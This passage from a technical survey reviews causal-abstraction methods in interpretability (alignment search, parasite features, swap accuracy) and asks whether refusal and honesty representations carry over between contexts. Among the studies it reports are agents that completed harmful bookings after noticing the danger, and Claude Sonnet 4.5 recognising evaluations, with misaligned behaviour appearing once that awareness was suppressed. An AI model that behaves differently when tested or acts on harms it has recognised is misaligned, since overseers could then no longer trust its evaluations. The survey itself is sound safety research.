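Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the standard way to find such a map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, freezes the network's weights, and samples many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the algorithm supplies the correct answer $y$ after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts $\phi$ to make the network give these answers:

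$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum \log p\big(y \mid x_{\text{base}},\ \text{swap}_\phi\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of held-out swaps after which the network's top answer matches the algorithm's.

DAS still depends on human labels, though less obviously than a probe does. A researcher who defines $B_1 = [x_1 = x_2]$ has labelled every input as "same" or "different".

### What counts as the same under a swap

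Swapping gives a precise criterion for equivalence. Two inputs agree on a variable when swapping the corresponding parts of their activations produces the output the algorithm predicts. For example, if $B_1$ is 1 for both inputs, swapping their $B_1$ coordinates should not change either output.

That requirement alone is too easy to meet. If the later layers don't use some part of the activation, swapping that part never changes the output, and all inputs would count as represented the same way. So swaps between inputs with different values must also change the output in the predicted way.

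To apply this to honesty, suppose a model first decides whether to disclose a mistake and then writes a reply about the subject. A researcher could fit an alignment map for "disclose" using only customer-service scenarios. The researcher could then use that map, without refitting it, to copy the "disclose" coordinates from a scenario where the model admits a billing error into a code-review scenario where it hides a bug. If the model uses the variable consistently, the new reply should admit the bug and still be about code. Transfer is a more demanding test for an intervention than for a probe, because the later layers have to respond to the copied coordinates as they would if the model had computed them in the code-review scenario.

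### Can causal role fix what an activation represents?

Passing a swap test shows that part of an activation has a certain causal role. Geiger and colleagues argue that this role can determine what the part represents. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, for example that $x_3$ and $x_4$ stand for two faces. $B_2$ then meets the three conditions for representation that they take from Harding. It carries information about whether the faces have the same expression, the system uses that information to answer, and $B_2$ can misrepresent the faces. If both faces are smiling and a researcher sets $B_2$ to 0, the system answers as though the expressions differed. On this view, neurons that play the role of $B_2$ in a network represent the same thing it does.

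Real networks fit algorithms imperfectly, which brings back the problem of misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it processes one pair of different faces as though they were the same. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network perfectly, and the odd answer would no longer count as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. The larger system might treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it, and simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better. Causal role therefore determines what a state represents only after we have chosen an algorithm.

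New inputs can help settle the choice. If a child's $B_2$ represents sameness in general, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces should also solve it with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, $B_2$ represents sameness only within a limited domain. Likewise, a variable that passes every swap within customer service might represent only honesty towards customers.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

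The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require alignment maps to be rotations, or even linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction the test is trivial. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
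4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers run. Most of the assumptions are plausible for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem supports the second assumption for last-token activations. The third can fail in theory if the vocabulary is large compared with the activation, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

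Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can assign it coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables. When a swap creates a new combination of coordinates, the inverse map can send that combination to an activation that produces the required answer. The map implements the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the answers.

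Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks for $\phi$. One task was the kind of sentence completion used to test Congruity, such as naming the person to whom John gave the drink. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, although neither model had learned the task. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

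Restricting the maps to linear ones gives more sensible results. In the largest model, linear IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while IIA with an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. But linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. On the equality task, linear IIA fell sharply in a small network's third layer, which might suggest that $B_1$ and $B_2$ were no longer there, although the drop disappeared with non-linear maps. Flexible maps may find variables the network doesn't use, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the two kinds of map. The dispute over how complex a probe may be raised the same problem and was never resolved.

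Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. Their learned maps worked on new sentences containing names seen in training, but when the training and test sentences used different names, IIA on the test sentences was low.

Geiger and colleagues reply by appealing to generalization. They accept that even a contorted map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher real control over the output. But they argue that some such implementations explain nothing. An explanation should predict behaviour on inputs we haven't tried, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do that. They cite a 2025 study led by Jing Huang in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's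 behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. By this reasoning, the held-out names are the most informative test in Sutter and colleagues' paper, and high IIA on familiar scenarios is poor evidence about a new context.

### Subspace illusions

Linear maps can mislead too. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion", and Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed their conclusion. Geiger is an author of both papers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute.

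The illusion needs two perpendicular directions. Along $d$, inputs with different values of a variable have different activations, but the later layers ignore this direction. Along $s$, the activations don't differ, but pushing them would change the output. Suppose two inputs differ by 2 along $d$, and a researcher swaps the part of their activations that lies along the diagonal $v = (d+s)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation then moves by

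$$(v \cdot 2d)\,v = \sqrt{2}\,v = d + s$$

On these inputs, the network's activations never move along $s$ without intervention. But moving them along $s$ changes the output, which makes $v$ appear to store a variable that the network uses.

Makelov and colleagues called such results unfaithful because they exploit a direction that the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly along an ignored direction. For example, two inputs might naturally differ by $d + s$, even though the later layers use only $s$. Swapping along $v$ again moves the activation by $d + s$, but this time it reproduces a difference that the network uses.

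The swaps are identical in the two cases, so IIA cannot tell them apart. Swapping only the part along $s$ can distinguish them, because it still changes the output in the genuine case but does nothing in the illusion, where the inputs don't differ along $s$. In a real network, though, the researcher would first have to work out which part of $v$ the later layers read.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues generalise the illusion to directions that the network does use, but for unrelated purposes. They first imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Yet an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls verb number, and swaps will then suggest that the subject's gender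 determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They call the combination a parasite feature.

Their mathematics shows why general linear maps are more prone to this than rotations. If a variable occupies one coordinate, any linear swap has the form

$$h_{\text{swap}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

The swap measures the difference between the two inputs' activations along $r$ and adds it along $w$. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same direction. A general linear map requires only that $r \cdot w = 1$, so the swap can measure a difference in gender and use it to change verb number, scaling the change up as much as necessary.

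The theorem says that a linear map can link an input feature to an output under three conditions:

- **Discrimination.** Along a direction $d$, activations with the feature all lie above $\delta_d$, and those without it all lie below $-\delta_d$.
- **Steering.** Along a direction $s$, the model gives one output above $\delta_s$ and the other below $-\delta_s$.
- **Separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and

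$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max} + \delta_s}{2\,\delta_d}$$

The gap is the smallest distance along $s$ from any activation to a steering threshold. The max is the largest distance along $s$ from zero to any activation. The spread is the largest difference along $d$ between two activations in the same class.

The inequality is easiest to understand when $d$ and $s$ are perpendicular. Let the map read along $d$ and write along $d + \lambda s$. In a swap between classes, the map reads a difference of at least $2\delta_d$. To change the output from any starting point, the swap has to move the activation by max $+\ \delta_s$, so $\lambda$ must exceed the right-hand side. A swap within a class must not cross a threshold, so $\lambda$ must be smaller than the left-hand side. For example, if $\delta_d = 5$, $\delta_s = 1$, the max is 3, the gap is 1 and the spread is 0.5, then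 any $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 2 satisfies both conditions. The conditions don't require the feature and the output to be connected in the model's own computation.

The proof also assumes that the model's ordinary answers match the algorithm's, since swapping an input with itself changes nothing. Rotations can also find parasite features, under stricter conditions. Because a rotation cannot amplify differences between activations, the classes must already be far enough apart along $d$ for the swap to push any activation past the steering threshold.

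#### Gender and verb number

Sutter and colleagues tested a deliberately absurd algorithm, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Each map they allowed was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. Swapping activations with these maps strongly shifted Pythia-1B's choice between singular and plural verbs on held-out sentences.

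The result also held in other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps using the more flexible maps at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for plain rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, at about 12, so the usual form of DAS may not be safe either. These models correctly write "is" after "the woman", so they don't follow the algorithm in ordinary use. The experiment therefore shows only that swaps can produce the predicted changes, not the full equivalence in the theorem.

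#### Carrying the one

The same thing happened with an algorithm that, unlike the gender one, is plausible. In two-digit addition, a model might compute a "carry-one" variable that records whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Rotations had failed to find a carry-one variable in it, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Sutter and colleagues then checked whether the model needed what the maps had found:

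| Intervention at layer 20 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the two dimensions found by the map | 98.8% |
| Remove two random dimensions (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The model adds almost as well without the supposed variable. This is strong evidence that it doesn't rely on those two dimensions, but it isn't proof, for the same reason as in amnesic probing.

In another check, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds. The model may still have a genuine carry-one variable elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

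#### A geometric diagnostic

To distinguish parasites from genuine variables, Sutter and colleagues moved activations from randomly chosen prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional space that each alignment map had found, and recorded how the output changed. For both parasites, the prompts' original activations formed two clusters separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other diagonal. They then fitted the same kind of map to genuine subject-verb number agreement. There, activations from singular prompts already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and activations from plural prompts lay in the region that produced plural verbs.

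The theorem allows parasites whose two directions are not perpendicular, and the diagnostic could miss them. For these cases, Sutter and colleagues rely on independent reasons to think that the input feature and the output are unrelated, as with gender and verb number.

Such reasons are harder to find for honesty. The activations for angry and calm customers may separate cleanly, and some other direction may make the model more or less candid. A map could combine the two and make it look as if the model decides whether to lie based on how angry the customer is. That hypothesis is believable, unlike the gender algorithm, so a researcher might accept it on high IIA alone.

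### Swaps between networks

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends swapping to pairs of networks. Each network gets its own rotation, and the method copies the shared coordinates from network $j$ into network $i$:

$$h_{\text{swap}} = Q_i^{-1}\big((I - D_i)\,Q_i\,h_i + D_j\,Q_j\,h_j\big)$$

Training includes swaps in both directions and swaps within each network. The score is the IIA of the worst direction, so a match in only one direction isn't enough.

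Grant trained small networks to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of responses. He compared recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next, with transformers. RSA and CKA gave fairly high similarity scores for their hidden states, but swapping activations between them mostly failed. Earlier work suggests this is because the transformers recompute the count at every step, so changing it at one step doesn't change what they do later. Similarity scores can't detect this difference because it concerns how the network uses the activation.

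Swapping was also a stricter test than stitching. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, while the swap methods needed about four dimensions. A stitched activation replaces the receiving network's whole activation, so it only has to be good enough to produce each output, whereas a swapped part has to work with the rest of the activation, which stays in place.

In another comparison, Grant trained recurrent networks to give the exact count, the count rounded to a multiple of 3, or the remainder when the count is divided by 4. Grant used DAS to find a number variable in each network, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than DAS swaps within a single network. So two networks can both represent number but do so in different ways.

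Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But swaps between two non-toxic models did not work significantly better than mixed swaps, so a poor match with a known non-toxic model would not show that a new model is toxic.

To compare contexts within one model, a researcher would have to change the method to fit a single rotation for both. Fitting one rotation for customer service and another for code review would repeat the mistake of ignoring differences in rotation between them.

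### How good is the accuracy score?

IIA can also miss faults in the algorithm itself. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 metrics on ten systems with known correct explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey simulation, a computer processor and a small transformer. The tests used both correct and deliberately broken explanations. Six further experiments used planted faults that are hard or impossible to notice without intervening, and IIA detected two of the six.

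IIA has several blind spots. It compares only final outputs, so errors in intermediate variables can go unnoticed. It uses only values that real inputs produce. It also never tests whether the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out are really irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose the causal abstraction error, which averages the mismatch over randomly chosen interventions:

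$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\text{mismatch}\Big(\text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big),\ \tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Some of these interventions add noise to the parts the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is right, the noise should have no effect. This measure detected all six faults with the noise and missed two without it.

The noise test would be hard to apply to honesty in a language model. The rest of the activation encodes the subject of the conversation, its language and much else that should affect the reply, so adding noise there would change the output even if the explanation of honesty were correct. The researcher would need to score only whether the reply is honest, which again requires labels.

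For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found that the number needed is inversely proportional to how often the explanation fails. If a model departs from an "honesty" algorithm in one scenario in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 random swaps for a 95% chance of finding at least one exception. The measure also takes the map as given, so it doesn't rule out the contorted maps behind the non-linear representation dilemma.

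### When the inputs change

An abstraction that holds for one set of inputs may fail for another. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) defines an abstraction as one that must hold in a chosen set of environments, where an environment is the probability distribution of a system's background conditions. Most methods learn an abstraction in a single environment. Requiring it to hold in every possible environment would be much stronger, but nobody could collect the data.

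In practice, they start from the environment $\hat\rho$ in the data and consider every environment within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They then choose the map with the smallest worst-case error:

$$\min_\tau\ \max_{\rho\,:\,\text{dist}(\rho,\hat\rho)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_i\big[\text{error}(\tau, \rho, i)\big]$$

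With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is ordinary learning in one environment. A larger $\varepsilon$ protects against bigger changes, but the map has to satisfy more constraints at once. In the experiments, the resulting maps were more robust to changed environments and to some errors in the assumed causal models than maps learned with existing methods.

The method assumes causal models of both the detailed system and its abstraction, with noise added to each variable. It has no direct counterpart yet for a large language model. Even if it did, a map made robust around customer-service data would be protected only against nearby changes, and code review may lie well outside that range. The researcher would have to include code-review scenarios in the data or make $\varepsilon$ large enough to reach them, and a single linear map might then no longer fit.

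## What would count as evidence of a consistent value or goal?

A model could recognise harm in the same way in customer service and in code review, but refuse harmful requests in only one. Recognising harm requires only a concept of harm, but a model values avoiding harm only if that concept also pushes its behaviour in a particular direction. A claim that a model's values are consistent therefore needs evidence about both the concept and its effects on behaviour, in every context the claim covers.

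### Shared concept, different valuation

Let $s(x)$ be the reading of request $x$ along a harm direction, and let $f_c$ convert that reading into a probability of refusal in context $c$:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x, c) = f_c\big(s(x)\big)$$

A model uses the same concept of harm in two contexts if the same reading $s$ separates harmful from harmless requests in both. It also applies the same valuation if $f_A = f_B$, so that the same amount of perceived harm makes refusal equally likely in both.

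Language models seem to use the same concept of harm in ordinary chat and when they have software tools, but not to value it the same way. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests as ordinary chat and as tasks to carry out with tools. The models refused 72.5% to 99.8% of the requests in chat, but only 9.6% to 79.4% with tools. Much of the drop appeared when the tools were visible, even if the prompt told the model to answer in prose. A harm direction fitted on chat still separated harmful from harmless requests with tools, though somewhat less well.

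Rodríguez and colleagues then compared requests with similar harm readings. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. With tools, the models started to refuse only at much higher readings. This comparison assumes that a given reading means the same amount of harm in both settings. Adding tools moved activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions. This general shift could explain part of the apparent difference in thresholds.

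Behavioural tests can find a similar gap without looking at activations. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer on tasks where they can recognise a danger only by combining facts from separate screens. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session. One page says that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Ten general-purpose configurations, using models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. Five proprietary configurations never exceeded 3.6%, though three of them left much of the harmless work unfinished.

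The agents recognised the danger when Zhou and colleagues asked them about the same pages. Those that reasoned in writing often noted the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway. The agents seem to have a general problem acting on what is on the screen, and this mainly explains their behaviour, rather than a concern for safety that appears only when they answer questions. In a control experiment with budget limits instead of safety limits, facts on the screen also had little influence on what the agents did, and they affected actions slightly less often than safety facts did.

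Refusal across languages is another unclear case. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that refuses unevenly across them. In a middle layer, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages had cosines of about 0.9, but the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts was much larger in English (a length of 37.4) than in the Indian languages (22 to 25). *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) also reports the clearest separation in English, in three other models. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm direction at every step of the reply, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Weaker recognition of harm could therefore explain some of the missing refusals, even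 though the directions nearly match.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify claims about networks using the causal ladder, Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions by the evidence they require. They illustrate its three rungs with refusal:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
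| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A probe can decode refusal at this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused refusal in that run | Whether the same holds for other inputs |

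Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, added a direction to a model's activations and made it refuse harmless instructions, such as a request for three health benefits of yoga. This shows that the direction can cause refusal, but not that harm normally activates it or does so in every context.

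A higher rung also doesn't make a claim more general, since a counterfactual result concerns a single run. Claims about consistency also need an argument that an effect measured in one setting holds in another. Joshi and colleagues point to the theory of transportability, which specifies when this inference is valid, and note that interpretability research has mostly not adopted it.

Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence determines a class of explanations but can't distinguish between its members. The equivalence criterion in this report concerns classes of inputs, not explanations. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetised, and a magnet will reveal the difference but looking at them or weighing them will not. Similarly, contrast pairs can't separate honesty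 from politeness if the honest reply is always the more polite one.

The same problem arises with contexts. "Refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in chat" predict the same behaviour in chat. More chat data, a better probe or more interventions in chat therefore can't distinguish them, and data from another context is needed.

Joshi and colleagues also surveyed how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 papers and compare the rung of the method with the rung of the wording for 186 claims. Of the 185 with valid scores, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method. The gap was two rungs for 12.4%, as when authors say a successful probe shows that the model "encodes" a property. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

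This figure measures ambiguous wording and doesn't imply that half the findings are wrong. It falls to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" are read as only conventional names. Seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately on which rung each claim belonged to, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Still, readers could take a sentence such as "the model represents harm the same way in both contexts" as a causal claim when the evidence is a probe.

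### How precise does the evidence need to be?

How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues propose a minimum standard for three common ones:

- To classify inputs, it is enough to know the representation up to an affine transformation, meaning an invertible linear map plus a shift. Such a transformation never stops a linear probe from separating two classes.
- To steer a model, a researcher has to know which subspace holds the concept, but not which axis within it means what.
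- To edit a single piece of knowledge, a researcher has to identify the individual element that holds it.

These are proposals, and Joshi and colleagues leave open which standards are sufficient in practice. The list doesn't cover consistent values, but we can work out part of what they require. Allowing a different unknown linear map in each context would be too loose because, like fitting a separate rotation for each context, it could line up any two harm directions.

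Applying the same invertible map $T$ in both contexts preserves whether two directions are equal. A transfer test also gives the same result if the probe is adjusted to the new coordinates. A consistency claim can therefore still hold under an unknown change of coordinates, as long as the change is the same in every context.

### Is practical success enough?

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by its practical results. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a goal that is hard to measure. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher of real progress towards the goal.

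One example is about consistency across contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When a team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for awareness of evaluation, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team didn't need a full account of what the direction represents to conclude that the original result was unreliable. But they measured the 8% rate under an intervention, and the rate in real use could be different.

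Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal, which is the identifiability requirement again. Both sides discuss probes built on features from sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues had predicted that these probes would generalise better to unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, but they mostly didn't. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to training data that did not determine which features should generalise. That explanation may be right, but a practical test revealed the failure.

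For consistent values, the two views lead to nearly the same experiment, because the obvious proxy task is to predict a model's behaviour in a context the researcher hasn't used. Practical success may be enough for a monitor that will operate only in contexts like the tested ones. The reply from Joshi and colleagues matters more when a developer wants to rely on a model's values in contexts that no proxy task covers.

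### From beliefs to values

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and not all of them suit values equally well.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. The reason for requiring it is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Readings of values can't be checked against facts in this way. If a probe agrees with human judgements of harm, that shows the model has the concept of harm, but it doesn't show that the model has the goal of avoiding harm. The closest substitute for accuracy is how well a reading predicts the model's own choices.

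*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses a study of this kind by Ren and colleagues, who asked models which of two conversations had made them happier and used the answers to calculate a utility score for each conversation. Linear probes trained to read these scores from activations predicted the choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the scores themselves. Williams objects that such studies don't adequately separate pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, judgements about what is good, or role-play. Role-play is also a problem for claims about values, because a model playing a helpful assistant might choose differently in another role.

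Coherent beliefs are logically consistent and survive rewording. The counterpart for values is consistent preferences. A model that prefers admitting a mistake to staying silent, and staying silent to lying, should prefer admitting to lying. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether models also value intermediate states as means to good outcomes. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and it disappeared when the links between states were unrealistic. But coherent preferences within each context aren't enough to show a consistent value, because a model could rank admitting a mistake first in customer service and last in code review and still be coherent in both.

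Uniformity concerns only the reading when applied to beliefs, but for a value it must also cover the response to that reading. The response can still vary with context, because a model that weighs harm against usefulness might reasonably tell a toxicologist more about poisons than it would tell an anonymous stranger. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which differences between contexts may change the response. Access to tools is a poor reason for a model to become more permissive, since a tool call can cause harm directly.

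A representation can count as a value only if the model uses it. Use is hard to test for beliefs because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but behave very differently. With a value, we can predict behavior more specifically, for example that more perceived harm leads to more refusals. Requiring use also fits the representationalist view of desire described in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), on which desiring something means having an internal state with that content and the appropriate causal powers.

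But behaviour depends on both beliefs and values. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that we are often uncertain about both in language models, so many combinations can explain the same action. If a coding agent fails to report a bug, it may not care about disclosure or may not have noticed the bug. To compare values across contexts, a researcher has to hold the relevant beliefs fixed, as Rodríguez and colleagues tried to do by matching harm readings.

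### Four activations

An invented example shows how different criteria can give conflicting results for the same model. Each activation has three coordinates, and the third records the context. The model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 0.25.

| Request | Activation | Sum of first two coordinates | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| A, harmless | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | No |
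| B, harmful | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | No |
| B, harmless | (0, −1, −1) | −1 | No |

The harm directions in contexts A and B, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are perpendicular. A pooled probe that adds the first two coordinates still identifies harm perfectly in both contexts. A Procrustes comparison, which centres and rotates the activations, also gives a perfect match, because the harmful and harmless activations are 2 apart in each context. A probe fitted in A uses only the first coordinate, so it gives both B requests a score of 0 and performs at chance there.

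Now suppose a researcher swaps activations along the diagonal $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h_{\text{swap}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,v$$

When the source is a harmful request from either context and the base is the harmless B request, the swap adds (1, 1, 0) to the base's activation. This changes it from (0, −1, −1) to (1, 0, −1), and the model refuses. The researcher might conclude that harm causes refusal in B, although the model never refuses a real B request. In effect, the swap reads harm from the second coordinate and writes it to the first, as a parasite feature would.

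In B, the rule "refuse if the source is harmful" correctly predicts the model's response for three of the four combinations of harmful and harmless bases and sources. It fails when both are harmful, because the swap changes nothing and the model still complies. Without a swap, "refuse if harmful" correctly predicts the response to only one of the two B requests, so the intervention makes the model look more consistent than it is. The swap also scores three out of four in A, where the model's ordinary behaviour follows the rule perfectly, so the score doesn't distinguish the two contexts.

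Copying only the first coordinate is more informative, but the result depends on the direction of the swap. With sources from A and bases from B, the rule is right in all four cases. With sources from B and bases from A, it is right in only two, because the first coordinate is 0 for both B requests, so the model never refuses. The later layers would respond to the harm signal in B if they received it, but harmful B requests don't produce it.

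A shared direction isn't enough either, as a variation of the example shows. If the B activations move to (1, 0, −1) for harmful and (−1, 0, −1) for harmless, and the model refuses when the sum of the first and third coordinates exceeds 0.5, a probe fitted in A works perfectly in B. But refusal requires a first coordinate above −0.5 in A and above 1.5 in B, so the model still complies with the harmful B request. This is a simple version of what Rodríguez and colleagues inferred about tools. Copying the first coordinate from a harmful A request into a harmless B request doesn't cause a refusal either, so in this case the swap reveals the problem.

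### Five tests for a consistency claim

An inconsistent model can meet any one of these criteria, so a claim that a model has a consistent value or goal should pass all of the following tests.

1. **Presence in each context.** Fit a separate probe in each context, and check that it does better than the wording of the prompt and the model's answer would allow by themselves. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to decode a path that was open to a model but that the model did not choose, and found that a probe could work it out by elimination once it knew the choice. In a redesigned experiment without this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1%, close to chance. As Sion stresses, such a failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

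2. **Transfer.** Apply a probe fitted in one context to the others without changing it. The original four-activation model fails this test, but the variation passes. A model could also fail and still behave consistently, if separate mechanisms lead to refusal in each context. But there would then be little reason to expect the same behaviour in a new context.

3. **Cross-context swaps.** Swap the candidate variable in both directions between contexts, and report each combination of base and source separately. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a successful swap in one direction. Some attention heads encode a model's next sub-goal in a coding task, and that encoding can trigger the same sub-goal in a different programming language, where it takes different tokens. This is good evidence of an abstract goal, though the contexts are close and a step in a program is much more temporary than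 a value.

4. **Matching natural behaviour.** Check that the model acts on the value when nobody intervenes. Both versions of the four-activation model fail this test in B. The researcher also has to rule out lack of ability. Zhou and colleagues did this with harmless versions of each task, which the general-purpose models nearly always completed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by estimating each model's abilities from subtasks and measuring how fully the model uses them towards a given goal.

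5. **Held-out contexts.** Repeat the other tests in contexts that played no part in fitting the probe, choosing the layer or defining the value. The sample size is then the number of contexts, so a thousand prompts from customer service still count as one. If a model passes in all of $n$ randomly chosen contexts, the 95% upper limit on the share of contexts where it would fail is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

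This is 26% for ten contexts and about 10% for thirty. The calculation assumes that the tested contexts are a random sample of those in which people will use the model, which is rarely true. A model that recognises tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did, may also treat every test as the same context.

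## Do probes for honesty, harm and values carry over to new situations?

Researchers have tested whether probes for truth, deception, harm, human values and agents' beliefs transfer to new situations. Most work in some situations and fail badly in others. A failure could mean that the model has no shared representation of the property, that the probe learned to detect something else, or that a single word such as "deception" covers several properties. If the probe learned to detect something else, its failure doesn't show whether the model is consistent.

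### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent truth linearly, so that a probe can separate true statements from false ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) reviews the dispute that followed. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. then found that probes also failed to carry over between tasks, and that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular.

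Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the failure on negation in 2024. As Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe it, they projected activations onto a plane with one direction for truth and another for polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. A simple model shows how this could work. Let $\tau$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let $p$ be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and suppose that

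$$h = \tau\, t + \tau p\, u$$

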